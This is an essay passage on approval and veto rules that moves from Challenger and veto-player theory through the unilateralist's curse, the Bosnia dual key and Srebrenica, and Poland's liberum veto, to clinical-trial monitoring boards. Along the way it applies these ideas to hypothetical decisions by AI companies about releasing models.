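The main argument for inside keyholders is that they know more. Boisjoly had inspected O-rings from earlier flights, and few outsiders could have matched his knowledge of them. Aldrich and Moore did not work for Thiokol or Marshall, but they relied on what Marshall told them. The readiness paperwork for the flight omitted the O-ring problem, even though the problem had led to a formal restriction on launches, which Mulloy had waived six times in a row.

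In the model, an outsider who knows less is still useful when pressure is high. If the outsider wrongly approves 30% of bad proposals instead of 10%, the mixed pair approves 16.5%, far fewer than the 50.5% that two insiders approve. The outsider's value falls much more if the insiders control the evidence. Suppose the insiders hide the bad results in half the cases where pressure decides the inside vote, and the outsider approves whenever they do. If the outsider's error rate is still 10% in all other cases, the pair approves 28% of bad proposals. If the insiders hide the results every time there is pressure, the pair approves 50.5%, the same as two insiders.

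Outsiders can reduce this dependence by collecting evidence themselves, but they often still need the insiders' cooperation. The auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so plants could run more cleanly that day. The engineers who repeated the readings came unannounced, which made it harder to prepare.

Outside keyholders also need to speak to the people who know the problem, not only to their managers. William Lucas, Marshall's director, was outside the formal chain of approval, but he spoke to Aldrich and Moore before the launch. At about five that morning, he heard that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that it had been resolved. He saw Kilminster's signed fax and did not pass the matter on. Lucas later testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. That claim is easy to make after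 an accident, but he would have learned of the engineers' opposition if he had called Boisjoly.

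## Veto-player theory and the difficulty of change

Keyholders who read the evidence correctly and feel no pressure may still refuse a proposal because they prefer a different outcome. Political scientists have studied such refusals in governments, where a new law may need the agreement of a president, two chambers or several coalition parties. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), George Tsebelis proposed a general theory of how these vetoes limit change, which he later expanded into a book, *Veto Players* (2002).

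### Which changes can pass

The theory starts from the status quo, the policy already in force. Each veto player has a favourite policy and accepts a new one only if it is closer to that favourite than the status quo is. The winset of the status quo is the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to it. If the winset is empty, at least one veto player will block any change. The unanimity core is the set of policies that no alternative can beat unanimously.

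Suppose two coalition parties must agree on a sales tax between 0% and 10%. One wants 3% and the other wants 7%. If the tax is now 1%, the first party accepts any rate above 1% and below 5%, because 5% is as far from 3% as 1% is. The second party accepts any increase. Both parties therefore accept any rate between 1% and 5%, and this range is the winset. In general, a party whose favourite is *x* accepts anything between the status quo *q* and 2*x* − *q*.

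If the tax is now 4%, the first party vetoes any increase and the second vetoes any cut. The same is true of every rate from 3% to 7%, so those rates form the core.

A third party that wants 5% changes nothing. When the tax is 1%, it accepts anything between 1% and 9%, which includes every rate the other two could agree on. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A party that wants 9% does make a difference, but only when the tax is high:

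| Current tax | Rates that can replace it, parties at 3% and 7% | With a party at 5% added | With a party at 9% added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Between 0% and 6% | Same | Same |
| 1% | Between 1% and 5% | Same | Same |
| 2% | Between 2% and 4% | Same | Same |
| 3% to 7% | None | Same | Same |
| 8% | Between 6% and 8% | Same | None |
| 9% | Between 5% and 9% | Same | None |
| 10% | Between 4% and 10% | Same | Between 8% and 10% |

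The party at 9% extends the core to everything from 3% to 9%. It doesn't affect changes from a very low tax, because it also wants an increase, and the party at 3% already limits how large the increase can be.

Adding a veto player never makes change easier, and makes it harder only if the new player's preferences lie outside the range the others already cover. On a single issue, only the two most extreme players matter, so ten parties with preferences ranging from 3% to 7% restrain the government no more than two parties at 3% and 7%. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, proves that this result, called absorption, also holds with several issues. If three parties' preferred combinations of tax and defence spending form a triangle, a fourth party whose preferred combination lies inside it adds no restraint.

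The theory assumes that players care equally about each issue and do not trade favours. Ganghof (2003) points out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that without those assumptions, even many veto players could easily agree if they cared about different things. One party might accept a higher tax in return for the defence budget it wants. Tsebelis leaves such deals out because they would make almost any outcome possible.

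### The advantage of making the proposal

The winset contains everything that could pass, and the player who makes the proposal can choose from it. If the current tax is 1% and the party that wants 3% makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it proposes 3% and gets it. If the party that wants 7% makes the offer, it proposes just under 5%. The proposer's advantage shrinks as the winset does. If the current tax were 2%, the two proposals would be 3% and just under 4%.

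Even an absorbed player gains from the power to make the offer. The party that wants a 5% tax blocks no change that the other players' vetoes don't already block, but if the tax is currently 0% and that party makes the offer, it gets exactly the 5% it wants.

Tsebelis argues that the US Congress has more influence over legislation than the term "presidential system" suggests, because Congress writes the bills and the president can only sign or veto them. In parliamentary systems, the government usually has more influence than parliament because it drafts most of the important laws.

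Veto players compare a proposal with the default outcome, which is usually but not always the status quo. Suppose the tax is 4%, but the law behind it is about to expire and there will be no tax unless both parties agree on a new one. The party that wants 3% now prefers any tax below 6% to no tax, so if the party that wants 7% makes the offer, it can raise the tax to almost 6%. If the 4% tax were permanent, neither party could change it.

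### Counting the veto players

Tsebelis distinguishes institutional veto players, which a constitution creates, from partisan ones, which are the parties in a governing coalition. The United States has three institutional veto players: the House, the Senate and the president. In a parliamentary system, the parties that form a stable majority count as veto players in place of the chamber they control. Tsebelis finally removes from the count any player that the others absorb.

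In 1986, for example, French president François Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from a government of his opponents. The government passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A president from the government's own side would probably have signed the decrees, so the power to refuse them would have made little difference.

A chamber or party can be a veto player even if its members disagree. If it decides by simple majority, it is usually more likely to accept a change when its members are divided, because different majorities can form behind different proposals. Change also becomes easier when a large majority can decide instead of everyone having to agree. In 1987, the member states of what is now the European Union gave up their individual vetoes over many laws and accepted decisions by a large majority. They then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single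 market within five years. The new voting rule probably helped a good deal, but governments willing to give up their vetoes presumably also wanted the market more than before.

Absences can have the opposite effect. If a proposal needs the votes of more than half of all members and a third of them are away, it needs about three-quarters of those present. If half are away, even unanimous support may not be enough.

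### Tests on labour laws and other reforms

*Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1999) tested the theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. The sample contained 75 significant laws, and governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer of them. Ganghof reads the results as showing that the most divided government passed about one law fewer than a single-party government, a sizeable difference given that the average country passed only five over the period.

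However, Ganghof notes that the result depends heavily on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, and would not be statistically significant without them. Three of the four were in office for a very long time, which gave them longer to pass laws.

A much larger test gave the theory only partial support. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) covers about 5,600 economic and social reforms from 13 countries over 20 years. Across all governments, the distance between the coalition parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms. But in coalitions that would have lost their majority if any party had left, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14 as the distance rose from its lowest to its highest value.

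This pattern makes sense if the veto players in the other governments were not simply the coalition parties. Some coalitions include a party whose votes they do not need, so the other members can outvote it. A minority government needs votes from the opposition, so an opposition party may have a veto. Tsebelis had argued that every coalition party is a veto player, because overriding a partner is politically damaging. The results suggest that this damage is often too small to give the partner a real veto.

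Other studies also disagree with one another. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (2009) found that veto players limited ministers' ability to change unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 countries between 1973 and 2000. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of budgets in 19 countries that supports the theory and a study of 52 international labour conventions that does not. Angelova and colleagues also found that governments introduced roughly a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank, so a sense of urgency can matter as much as the distribution of vetoes.

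### Unclear players and hidden preferences

Researchers can make the theory fit almost any outcome if they choose the veto players after the outcome is known. Ganghof's example is a study of British pension reform. Under the theory, Britain's single-party government should have been able to do as it liked, but it made significant concessions, which the study explained by treating parts of the government as separate veto players. Veto players can also change over time. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) observe that Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished institutional veto players, while Australia and Germany kept theirs.

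Preferences are even harder to establish. Tsebelis relied mainly on experts' ratings of parties on a left-right scale, which are a crude guide to what a party wants on working hours. Ganghof argues that if the test had failed, researchers would have blamed the ratings rather than the theory, so the test's success is only weak evidence for the theory. He suggests treating the theory as a framework for analysis rather than something a statistical test can refute.

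Veto players' preferences can also change during the period under study. After the United States cut its income tax rates in 1986, many other countries followed, including Australia and New Zealand under Labour governments that did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich. Tsebelis attributes the large cuts in these two countries to single-party government. Ganghof replies that finance ministers had changed their minds about what high tax rates would achieve, and that other veto players in the same country may have done so too. Australia's Senate could have vetoed the cuts but did not.

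A player may also refuse a policy it prefers to the status quo in order to deny a rival the credit. In Ganghof's version of the model, a player's sacrifice ratio is the greatest distance it will accept between a new policy and its favourite, as a share of the distance between the status quo and its favourite. In the earlier example, where the tax is 1%, the status quo is 6 points from the favourite of the party at 7%. If that party is now in opposition and has a ratio of 0.6, it accepts nothing more than 3.6 points away, so the party at 3% must offer 3.4% instead of 3%. If the ratio were below one-third, the two could not agree on any change, although both would prefer a tax of 4% to the current 1%.

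### Vetocracy and the case for stability

Tsebelis predicts when policy will be stable but does not say whether stability is good. In his account, a country with many veto players tends to keep its existing policies, whether they produce high deficits, as in Italy, or low ones, as in Switzerland. People will want more vetoes if they like the present policy and fewer if they don't.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the word "vetocracy" for a government in which so many actors can block decisions that nobody can govern effectively. His main example is the United States. Critics of American state and local government similarly complain that housing and railways become slow and expensive to build when many bodies can stop them. Fukuyama also warns that paralysis can make voters turn to populists or authoritarian leaders who promise to ignore the obstacles. Judges and officials can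 still make decisions when legislators cannot agree, and Tsebelis argues that they then gain power because legislators find it hard to overrule them.

Defenders of vetoes reply that a government that can easily change its policies can also take away people's rights easily. Michael Munger, in a review of Tsebelis's book for the Independent Institute, cherishes the stability of American policy and doubts that even Poland's liberum veto, which let one member end a session of parliament, was as harmful as most people think. Stability also makes a government's promises more believable. A company may be more willing to build a factory if several bodies had to agree before the government could seize it or tax it heavily. Tsebelis cites research by Witold Henisz, who found more investment and growth where governments could not easily change the economic rules.

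But a veto protects whoever benefits from the status quo, whether or not they deserve protection. Montesquieu wanted a separate chamber for the nobility because commoners would otherwise outvote the nobles. Munger wonders how the United States would have developed under the system of mutual vetoes proposed by John C. Calhoun, a nineteenth-century politician and leading defender of slavery. A veto over abolition would have protected the slaveholding minority and harmed the people they enslaved. The case for a veto therefore depends on how bad the status quo is and how much worse a change could make it.

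### What a second keyholder adds

Suppose an AI company ranks access to a model from 0, where only its own staff can use it, to 10, where anyone can download it. Access is now at 2 and the chief executive wants 7. If the head of safety also wants 7, they will agree to the move. The second approval then doesn't limit what the chief executive wants to do, though it may still catch an error, such as a misread test result. If the head of safety wants 3, access cannot reach 4, because 4 is as far from 3 as the current level is.

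The outcome also depends on who writes the release plan. A chief executive who drafts it can get almost 4, while a head of safety who drafts it can get 3. A keyholder who can only accept or refuse a finished plan therefore has less influence than one who can propose a different plan.

An extra keyholder can also make it harder to correct a release. Suppose access has reached 8, and the chief executive and head of safety want to reduce it to 7. A head of product who wants 9 would block the reduction if it needed everyone's approval. The company can avoid this by requiring joint approval only to widen access, and letting a single keyholder restrict it.

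## Who can stop what, and what happens in a deadlock

If a company requires every keyholder's approval to widen access to a model but lets any one of them restrict it, both rules make it more likely that the public goes without the model. The company could change the rules to favor access instead, even if the same people voted and held the same views.

### The same votes, different results

Suppose three of five keyholders want the public to have a model and two do not.

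| Model now | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | All five must agree to release it | Stays unreleased |
| Public | Any one can withdraw it | Withdrawn |
| Public | All five must agree to withdraw it | Stays public |
| Unreleased | Any one can release it | Released |

Under a unanimity requirement, the default stands unless every keyholder agrees to change it, and a company can change that default without changing the voting rule. One supporter can keep a model public indefinitely if permission to offer it lasts until all five keyholders revoke it, but one objector can end that permission if it expires each year unless all five renew it.

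When any one person can halt a project, a mistaken halt becomes more likely the longer the project runs. If each of five people has a 2% chance of wrongly objecting in any month, the chance of at least one wrongful halt is about 10% in a month and 70% over a year.

Toyota can tolerate frequent stops because its assembly line restarts quickly. When a worker pulls the cord, a signal calls the team leader, and the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. If the leader solves the problem by then, nothing stops. Otherwise that part of the line halts, usually briefly. Suppose a stop costs €500 and a fault that slips through costs €20,000. The cord then saves money if more than one stop in 40 catches a real fault. If restarting raised the cost of each stop to €1 million, letting every such fault through would be cheaper. An organisation that wants people to use a stop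 rule should therefore try to make restarts cheap as well as protect whoever objects.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the opposite of proceed-by-all, a situation in which anyone can act alone. In one example, the landowner Thomas Austin released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have released rabbits, but it took only one who thought it harmless, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

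If any one of five people can act alone, and each independently favours acting in 10% of cases where it would be harmful, the chance that nobody acts is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so someone acts in 41% of those cases. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, this happens even though nobody is reckless and everyone wants the best for the group. Each person estimates the value of an action with a random error that is as likely to be too low as too high. The most optimistic person decides whether the action happens, and in a larger group that person is more likely to be badly wrong. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four people, at least one does so about half the time. With twenty, the number of countries in the paper's example of cooling the planet by spraying aerosols, the figure is 97%.

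The curse has a mirror image when any member can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides. For five people who each make the wrong judgement 10% of the time, independently, the results are:

| Rule | Bad proposals that go ahead | Good proposals that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

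Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve only a country's own interests, but others may come from a different view of the common good. In 2011, for instance, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks.

A second key inside each company reduces the curse without removing it. Suppose five companies could each release the same dangerous technology, and each needs approval from two keyholders. If each keyholder wrongly approves 10% of bad releases and their errors are independent, each company approves 1% of bad releases, and at least one company goes ahead in about 5% of bad cases. That is far below the 41% expected with one keyholder per company, but still about five times each company's own rate.

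### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people reduce their willingness to act or block alone by just enough to cancel the group's bias. One of several ways they suggest to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding, but people may not know who else could act, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act.

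If the group's members can't talk to each other, each can ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a member should then act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four, instead of above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, argues that people are wrong to treat the curse as a problem for all agents. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational agents can manage it, but doubt that humans can do the calculation in practice.

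People can also keep their own opinion and let the group decide what to do. They might follow existing laws, hold a majority vote or, if they can't vote, imagine how a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

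Holding a vote means deciding who can take part. If only those able to act can vote, the electorate leaves out anyone who didn't develop the technology because they thought it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the others might fairly exclude a participant who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

The main objection is that people who defied the majority have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have improved history overall, but they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote on the leak might have included the public. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. Past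 societies may also have discouraged independent action so strongly that the unilateralist's curse partly corrected the balance.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks caution is most needed with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups.

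The advice is harder to accept when it means a lone objector should give way. If keyholders with a veto all follow an imagined majority vote, a unanimity rule becomes majority rule. In the five-person example, false refusals would fall from 41% to 0.9%, but false approvals would rise from 0.001% to 0.9%. An organisation that chose unanimity because a false approval would be catastrophic should want the objector to hold firm, at least until someone has answered the objection.

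### The dual key in Bosnia

From 1993 to 1995, the UN and NATO shared control of air power in Bosnia, and either could prevent its use. The Security Council had declared six places, including Sarajevo and Srebrenica, "safe areas" for people under attack by Bosnian Serb forces. The UN peacekeepers there were few and lightly armed, so they depended on NATO aircraft.

The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), a report by the secretary-general, describes the two-key rules for air power that NATO adopted in August 1993. The UN secretary-general had to authorise the first use of air power. Air strikes then needed the agreement of both the UN force commander and NATO's southern commander. The UN distinguished these strikes, which could hit distant targets for a wider military or political purpose, from close air support, which protected peacekeepers under attack.

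The two organisations wanted different things from the arrangement. NATO hoped to force the Serbs to lift the siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials worried about revenge attacks on their staff. Even so, the threat of strikes sometimes worked. Serb forces pulled back from two mountains near Sarajevo that August, and UN officers partly credited the threat.

The first request for air support came in March 1994, when a Serb tank shelled Bihać, and approval took so long that the aircraft never attacked. A month later, a Serb missile shot down a NATO aircraft near Goražde, and NATO's commander refused to risk more aircraft against targets such as single tanks. In November, NATO wanted to disable an entire Serb-held airfield, but the UN agreed only to strikes on the runway.

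On 25 May 1995, the UN's special representative, its senior civilian in the region, approved strikes on Serb ammunition bunkers. Thirteen minutes later, a NATO officer reported that aircraft had hit them. After more strikes the next day, Serb forces seized several hundred UN personnel and handcuffed some of them to possible targets. The special representative then told the UN commander in Bosnia that the safety of UN personnel took priority over carrying out the mandate.

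The Serbs could do little to NATO's pilots, but they could easily reach the UN's peacekeepers. Because NATO and the UN both had to approve air strikes, the Serbs could prevent them by frightening just one of the two organisations.

### Srebrenica

Serb forces attacked Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. The Dutch battalion there had to request air support through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb. If each headquarters independently passed on 80% of justified requests, only 51% would get through. Staff in Sarajevo turned down the battalion's requests between 6 and 8 July. Their superiors in Zagreb apparently agreed with the refusal on 8 July, but staff at UN headquarters in New York seem not to have known of the requests.

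On 9 July, the UN warned the Serbs that an attack on a new Dutch position south of the town would bring in NATO aircraft. Serb infantry advanced the next evening, and this time staff in Sarajevo approved the battalion's request and passed it to Zagreb. The force commander decided to wait until morning because it was dark and aircraft might hit the wrong people. The Dutch commander also thought air support would not be useful yet, but wanted it ready by six.

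| Time on 11 July | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 07:00 | Dutch soldiers waited in bunkers for strikes they thought would come automatically, while headquarters waited for word of a new attack |
| 07:45 | The battalion apparently asked for close air support |
| About 10:00 | A request reached Sarajevo, where staff asked for more targets |
| About 11:00 | The request reached Zagreb and the Serbs resumed their attack, but the aircraft had needed to go back to Italy for fuel |
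| 12:17 | The special representative approved the request |
| 14:07 | Serb soldiers raised their flag in the town |
| About 14:40 | Two NATO aircraft dropped two bombs |

Serb forces threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the refugees. The Dutch defence minister asked the special representative to call off the aircraft, and NATO stopped. Over the following days, Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys.

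The Dutch soldiers believed that strikes would go ahead unless the Serbs withdrew, while their headquarters believed that none would happen without another report. A written rule for what would happen if nobody acted further, known to everyone in the chain of command, might have saved several hours.

The refusals of air support at Srebrenica, and most of the delay, came from within the UN, so removing NATO's key would not have helped. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015), participants at a later conference agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered an effective response. That is a fair judgement on the whole war, but the larger problem at Srebrenica was the number of people within the UN who could refuse a request.

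Nobody can know whether earlier air strikes would have saved Srebrenica. Serb documents suggest that the attackers at first had limited aims and decided to take all of it only after meeting little resistance. If so, the early refusals did more harm than the delays on the last day. The UN officials had serious reasons for caution. They feared that strikes would draw them into the war, cut off aid to civilians, provoke revenge, and slip out of their control once begun. The secretary-general, who had run UN peacekeeping at the time, later wrote that they had been wrong to keep saying publicly that they did not want to use air power.

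### How the key changed

Ministers met in London ten days after Srebrenica fell and promised a decisive response to any attack on Goražde. NATO then authorised air strikes to defend Goražde for as long as UN and NATO commanders jointly thought necessary, and soon extended this to the other remaining safe areas. The UN secretary-general gave the UN's key to the force commander, so its approval of air strikes no longer depended on a civilian official.

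On 28 August, a mortar shell killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. The force commander was away, so the UN commander in Sarajevo held the key. He first made sure that the last exposed peacekeepers had left Serb-held territory, then turned the key at about eight that evening without consulting his superiors. UN headquarters in New York learned of it six hours later.

NATO's commander agreed, and the strikes were to continue until both commanders judged that the threat to Sarajevo had ended, so neither could end the campaign alone. In July, by contrast, a request from one government had been enough to stop the aircraft. The special representative told the Bosnian Serb leader that UN officials could not stop the campaign.

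The bombing began on 30 August. After a pause for talks, the commanders resumed it on 5 September because the Serbs had not withdrawn their heavy weapons. The warring parties initialled a peace agreement in November. The new rule probably helped, but so did moving the peacekeepers out of reach, bringing in heavy artillery and, above all, Croatian offensives that had weakened the Serbs. If the UN had changed only the rule, Serb forces could have taken hostages again.

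### Poland's liberum veto

The parliament of Poland–Lithuania, the Sejm, had a much more extreme unanimity rule. From the mid-seventeenth century, any member could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. An essay in Teologia Polityczna describes an early case from 1652, when a member named Siciński objected to extending the session and left. The speaker suspended business, hoping Siciński would return and withdraw his veto, but a search failed to find him. After nearly two days, the Sejm broke up without passing anything.

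If any member of a 150-person assembly could veto a decision alone, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so in a given session, someone would use the veto in 78% of sessions. Outsiders could make a veto more likely by bribing a single member. In Poland-Lithuania, the liberum veto most benefited neighbours who wanted the country to stay weak. Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, describes how Russia, with Prussia's help, protected the veto in the eighteenth century because it blocked reform.

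Historians disagree about how much damage it did before then. Czapliński, in *Das Problem der Einstimmigkeit im polnischen Sejm im 17. Jahrhundert*, recalls that leading older historians took a very bleak view. Another essay in Teologia Polityczna argues that the veto was less destructive at first, since the political system could still unite in a crisis. *Między wolnością a kryzysem* (2021) describes the Sejm as paralysed between 1697 and 1763, but also finds that it partly did its job under Augustus II, who reigned for most of the first half of that period. Since the Sejm was already working badly by 1697 and foreign powers had several ways to interfere, the veto was probably a major cause of the paralysis but not the only one.

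### What happens without an answer

Suppose keyholders answer 70% of requests in time, and 10% of their answers are wrong, whether the proposal is good or bad. If silence means refusal, 7% of bad proposals pass and 37% of good ones fail. If silence means approval, 37% of bad proposals pass and 7% of good ones fail. The default therefore matters most when keyholders are overworked or absent.

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. If the agency misses its target date, the drug stays off the market, as it would after a refusal. This default favours people whom a bad drug would harm and companies that sell existing treatments, at the expense of patients the new drug would have helped.

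**Approval after a deadline.** Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If the government does nothing, they may go ahead. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they must eventually go to court to block the deal. Letting mergers proceed by default favours the companies, especially when the government has too few staff to examine every merger, but it also spares harmless mergers a long delay.

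A deadlock can be resolved by **escalation** to a higher authority. Under the EU's privacy law, if national regulators cannot agree about a company that operates in several countries, a board of all the regulators makes a binding decision. The Irish regulator proposed fining WhatsApp no more than €50 million, but after other regulators objected and the board ruled, the fine issued in 2021 was €225 million. Escalation favours the side with more support from the higher authority. If that authority is a chief executive who wants to launch the model, escalation comes close to automatic approval.

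**A casting vote** can break a deadlock. The US vice president breaks ties in the Senate, which favours the vice president's party. The Speaker of Britain's House of Commons also breaks ties, but by convention votes to allow further debate or, failing that, to leave things as they are. If there are only two keyholders, giving one a casting vote makes that person the sole decision-maker and the other an adviser.

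A US federal court can order an emergency halt before the other side has had a chance to respond. The order lapses within 14 days unless the court extends it for a good reason or the other side consents to an extension. This favours the objector at first and the proposer later, because the objector must soon produce evidence. A halt like this suits a keyholder who has seen a warning sign but needs time to investigate it. But if the investigation will take two months, a 14-day halt may only postpone a mistake.

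### When refusal is the safe default

Refusal is safe when the present situation is tolerable and stable, the proposer can try again, and the action would be hard to undo. Publishing a model's weights usually meets these conditions. Suppose the keyholders would miss a disastrous flaw in one release in 200, and another week of testing would catch half of these flaws. If a disaster does 10,000 times as much harm as a week's delay, the extra week prevents, on average, 25 times as much harm as it causes.

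Delay is harmful when the danger is already under way or an opponent gains from waiting. At Srebrenica, each refusal left the peacekeepers and the refugees in a worse position. Likewise, if a public model is giving out instructions for making a poison, one keyholder should be able to take it offline at once. The others should review the decision afterwards, because they can restore access if the alarm was false.

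Some urgent actions, such as air strikes, are also hard to reverse, and letting one person act alone would bring back the unilateralist's curse. Keyholders can save time by agreeing in advance on the conditions for acting, so that in an emergency they only have to check whether those conditions are met. AI companies could likewise agree in advance on conditions that would automatically pause training. But an opponent who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it. The UN force commander in Bosnia kept the criteria for air strikes vague in 1993 for that reason. This may have helped to deter attacks, but it also left his own side to argue about each case during the shelling.

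## Data safety monitoring boards and ethics review boards

Before an experiment begins, medical researchers often agree on which results would end it. An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, must approve a study on people before it starts. During many large trials, a separate data safety monitoring board (or data monitoring committee) examines the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. Both boards conduct merit reviews, but they have very different legal powers.

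### A veto and a recommendation

A US ethics board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board judges whether the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. It can approve a study, refuse it or require changes.

Under the federal rule 45 CFR 46.112, university officials may block a study that the ethics board approved, but they may not approve one that it refused, as the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same rule to the research it regulates (eCFR, *Review by institution*). A university president can ask the board to reconsider a profitable trial that it refused. The board can also suspend or end its approval if a study breaks its requirements or causes unexpected serious harm.

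A monitoring board usually has no such veto. The sponsor, which is the company or public body responsible for the trial, sets up the board and keeps the formal authority to decide. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the board's task as making recommendations. FDA rules require a board only for emergency research on patients who have not given consent. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government research funder, requires one for multi-site trials that carry a potential risk. Many trials have no board. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, cites a study in which 29% of the plans approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003 included one.

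Sponsors nearly always follow a monitoring board's recommendation to stop a trial, partly because the board sees results by treatment group and they normally do not. To reject the recommendation, a sponsor would have to decide without those results or look at them and risk biasing the trial.

A sponsor would also have to answer to others. It must investigate whether it needs to report a safety recommendation to the FDA, and the agency can request the board's records after the trial. *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)* describes a Dutch trial for teenagers with bowel disease in which a sponsor that did not fully follow the board's advice had to send that advice to the ethics committee and explain why. A drug company also needs regulators and doctors to trust its results, and it would struggle to earn that trust after ignoring a warning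 about deaths.

These pressures depend on the board being separate from the sponsor. *A single-center, double-blind, randomized, placebo-controlled, two-arm study* describes a trial of the drug sirolimus in which the sponsor, a doctor, acted as the monitoring committee. The trial plan acknowledges the conflict of interest and notes that a separate organisation conducts the trial. But the committee can't correct the sponsor's misjudgment of a safety problem, because the two are the same person.

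### How a monitoring board works

A monitoring board works under a charter, which sets out its task, its meeting schedule, the data it will see and the recommendations it can make. The FDA wants every member to agree to the charter before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Otherwise, members could change the rules after seeing which treatment was ahead.

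Most monitoring boards combine doctors who know the disease with at least one statistician. The FDA advises against members with continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their pay for serving on the board. It also advises against people known to have strong views on the treatment. Applying this advice too strictly would exclude most experts in the field, since they have usually worked with someone involved in the trial. The FDA therefore lets the sponsor's staff and the investigators share what they know with the board, but only in limited ways.

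A data safety monitoring board's meetings have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and investigators can discuss recruitment, missing data and other matters that do not reveal which treatment is doing better. Only the board's members and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed session, where they compare the treatment groups. If investigators learned that a drug was doing better, they might stop enrolling patients because new patients could be assigned to the placebo, or they might judge borderline symptoms differently.

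Some boards also hide the treatment names from themselves. *Stopping the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study Early for Efficacy* describes a heart failure trial whose board saw most results under the labels A and B. Two side effects would have revealed which group received the drug, so the statisticians labelled the groups X and Y in those results. Several members wanted to know the real names immediately, but the board kept the labels because its members did not all agree. It could still remove them later if needed.

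### Stopping boundaries

Checking a trial's results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a board tests for a difference five times during the trial, each time using a test that is wrong 5% of the time. The board will find a difference at least once in about 14% of such trials.

An O'Brien-Fleming boundary, named after two statisticians, keeps the total at 5% by demanding much stronger evidence early on. Suppose a trial with two equal groups will run until 500 patients have died, and the board checks after every 100 deaths. The boundary then amounts to the same gap at each check, 2.04 × √500, or about 46 deaths, where 2.04 is the constant for five evenly spaced checks. A gap of 46 is enormous among the first 100 deaths but modest among 500:

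| Deaths so far | Split that reaches the boundary | How often chance alone would give such a gap | Apparent reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 and 73 | About 1 in 200,000 | 63% |
| 200 | 77 and 123 | About 1 in 800 | 37% |
| 300 | 127 and 173 | About 1 in 120 | 27% |
| 400 | 177 and 223 | About 1 in 45 | 21% |
| 500 | 227 and 273 | About 1 in 25 | 17% |

Boards treat a statistical stopping boundary as a guide and also consider other evidence. *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial*, by Friedman, DeMets and Hardy, describes a trial of propranolol in 3,837 people that ended nine months early because the drug clearly worked. The board considered several statistical methods and what the consent form had told participants.

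A board can require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. The FDA considers this usually appropriate, because ending a trial that seems to be hurting people requires less proof than declaring that a drug works.

### The CAST trial

Heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors believed that suppressing these beats would save lives, and they were already prescribing the drugs encainide and flecainide for this purpose. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief by comparing the two drugs and a third, moricizine, with a placebo.

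The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had planned a statistical test only for benefit. In March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled, the monitoring board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

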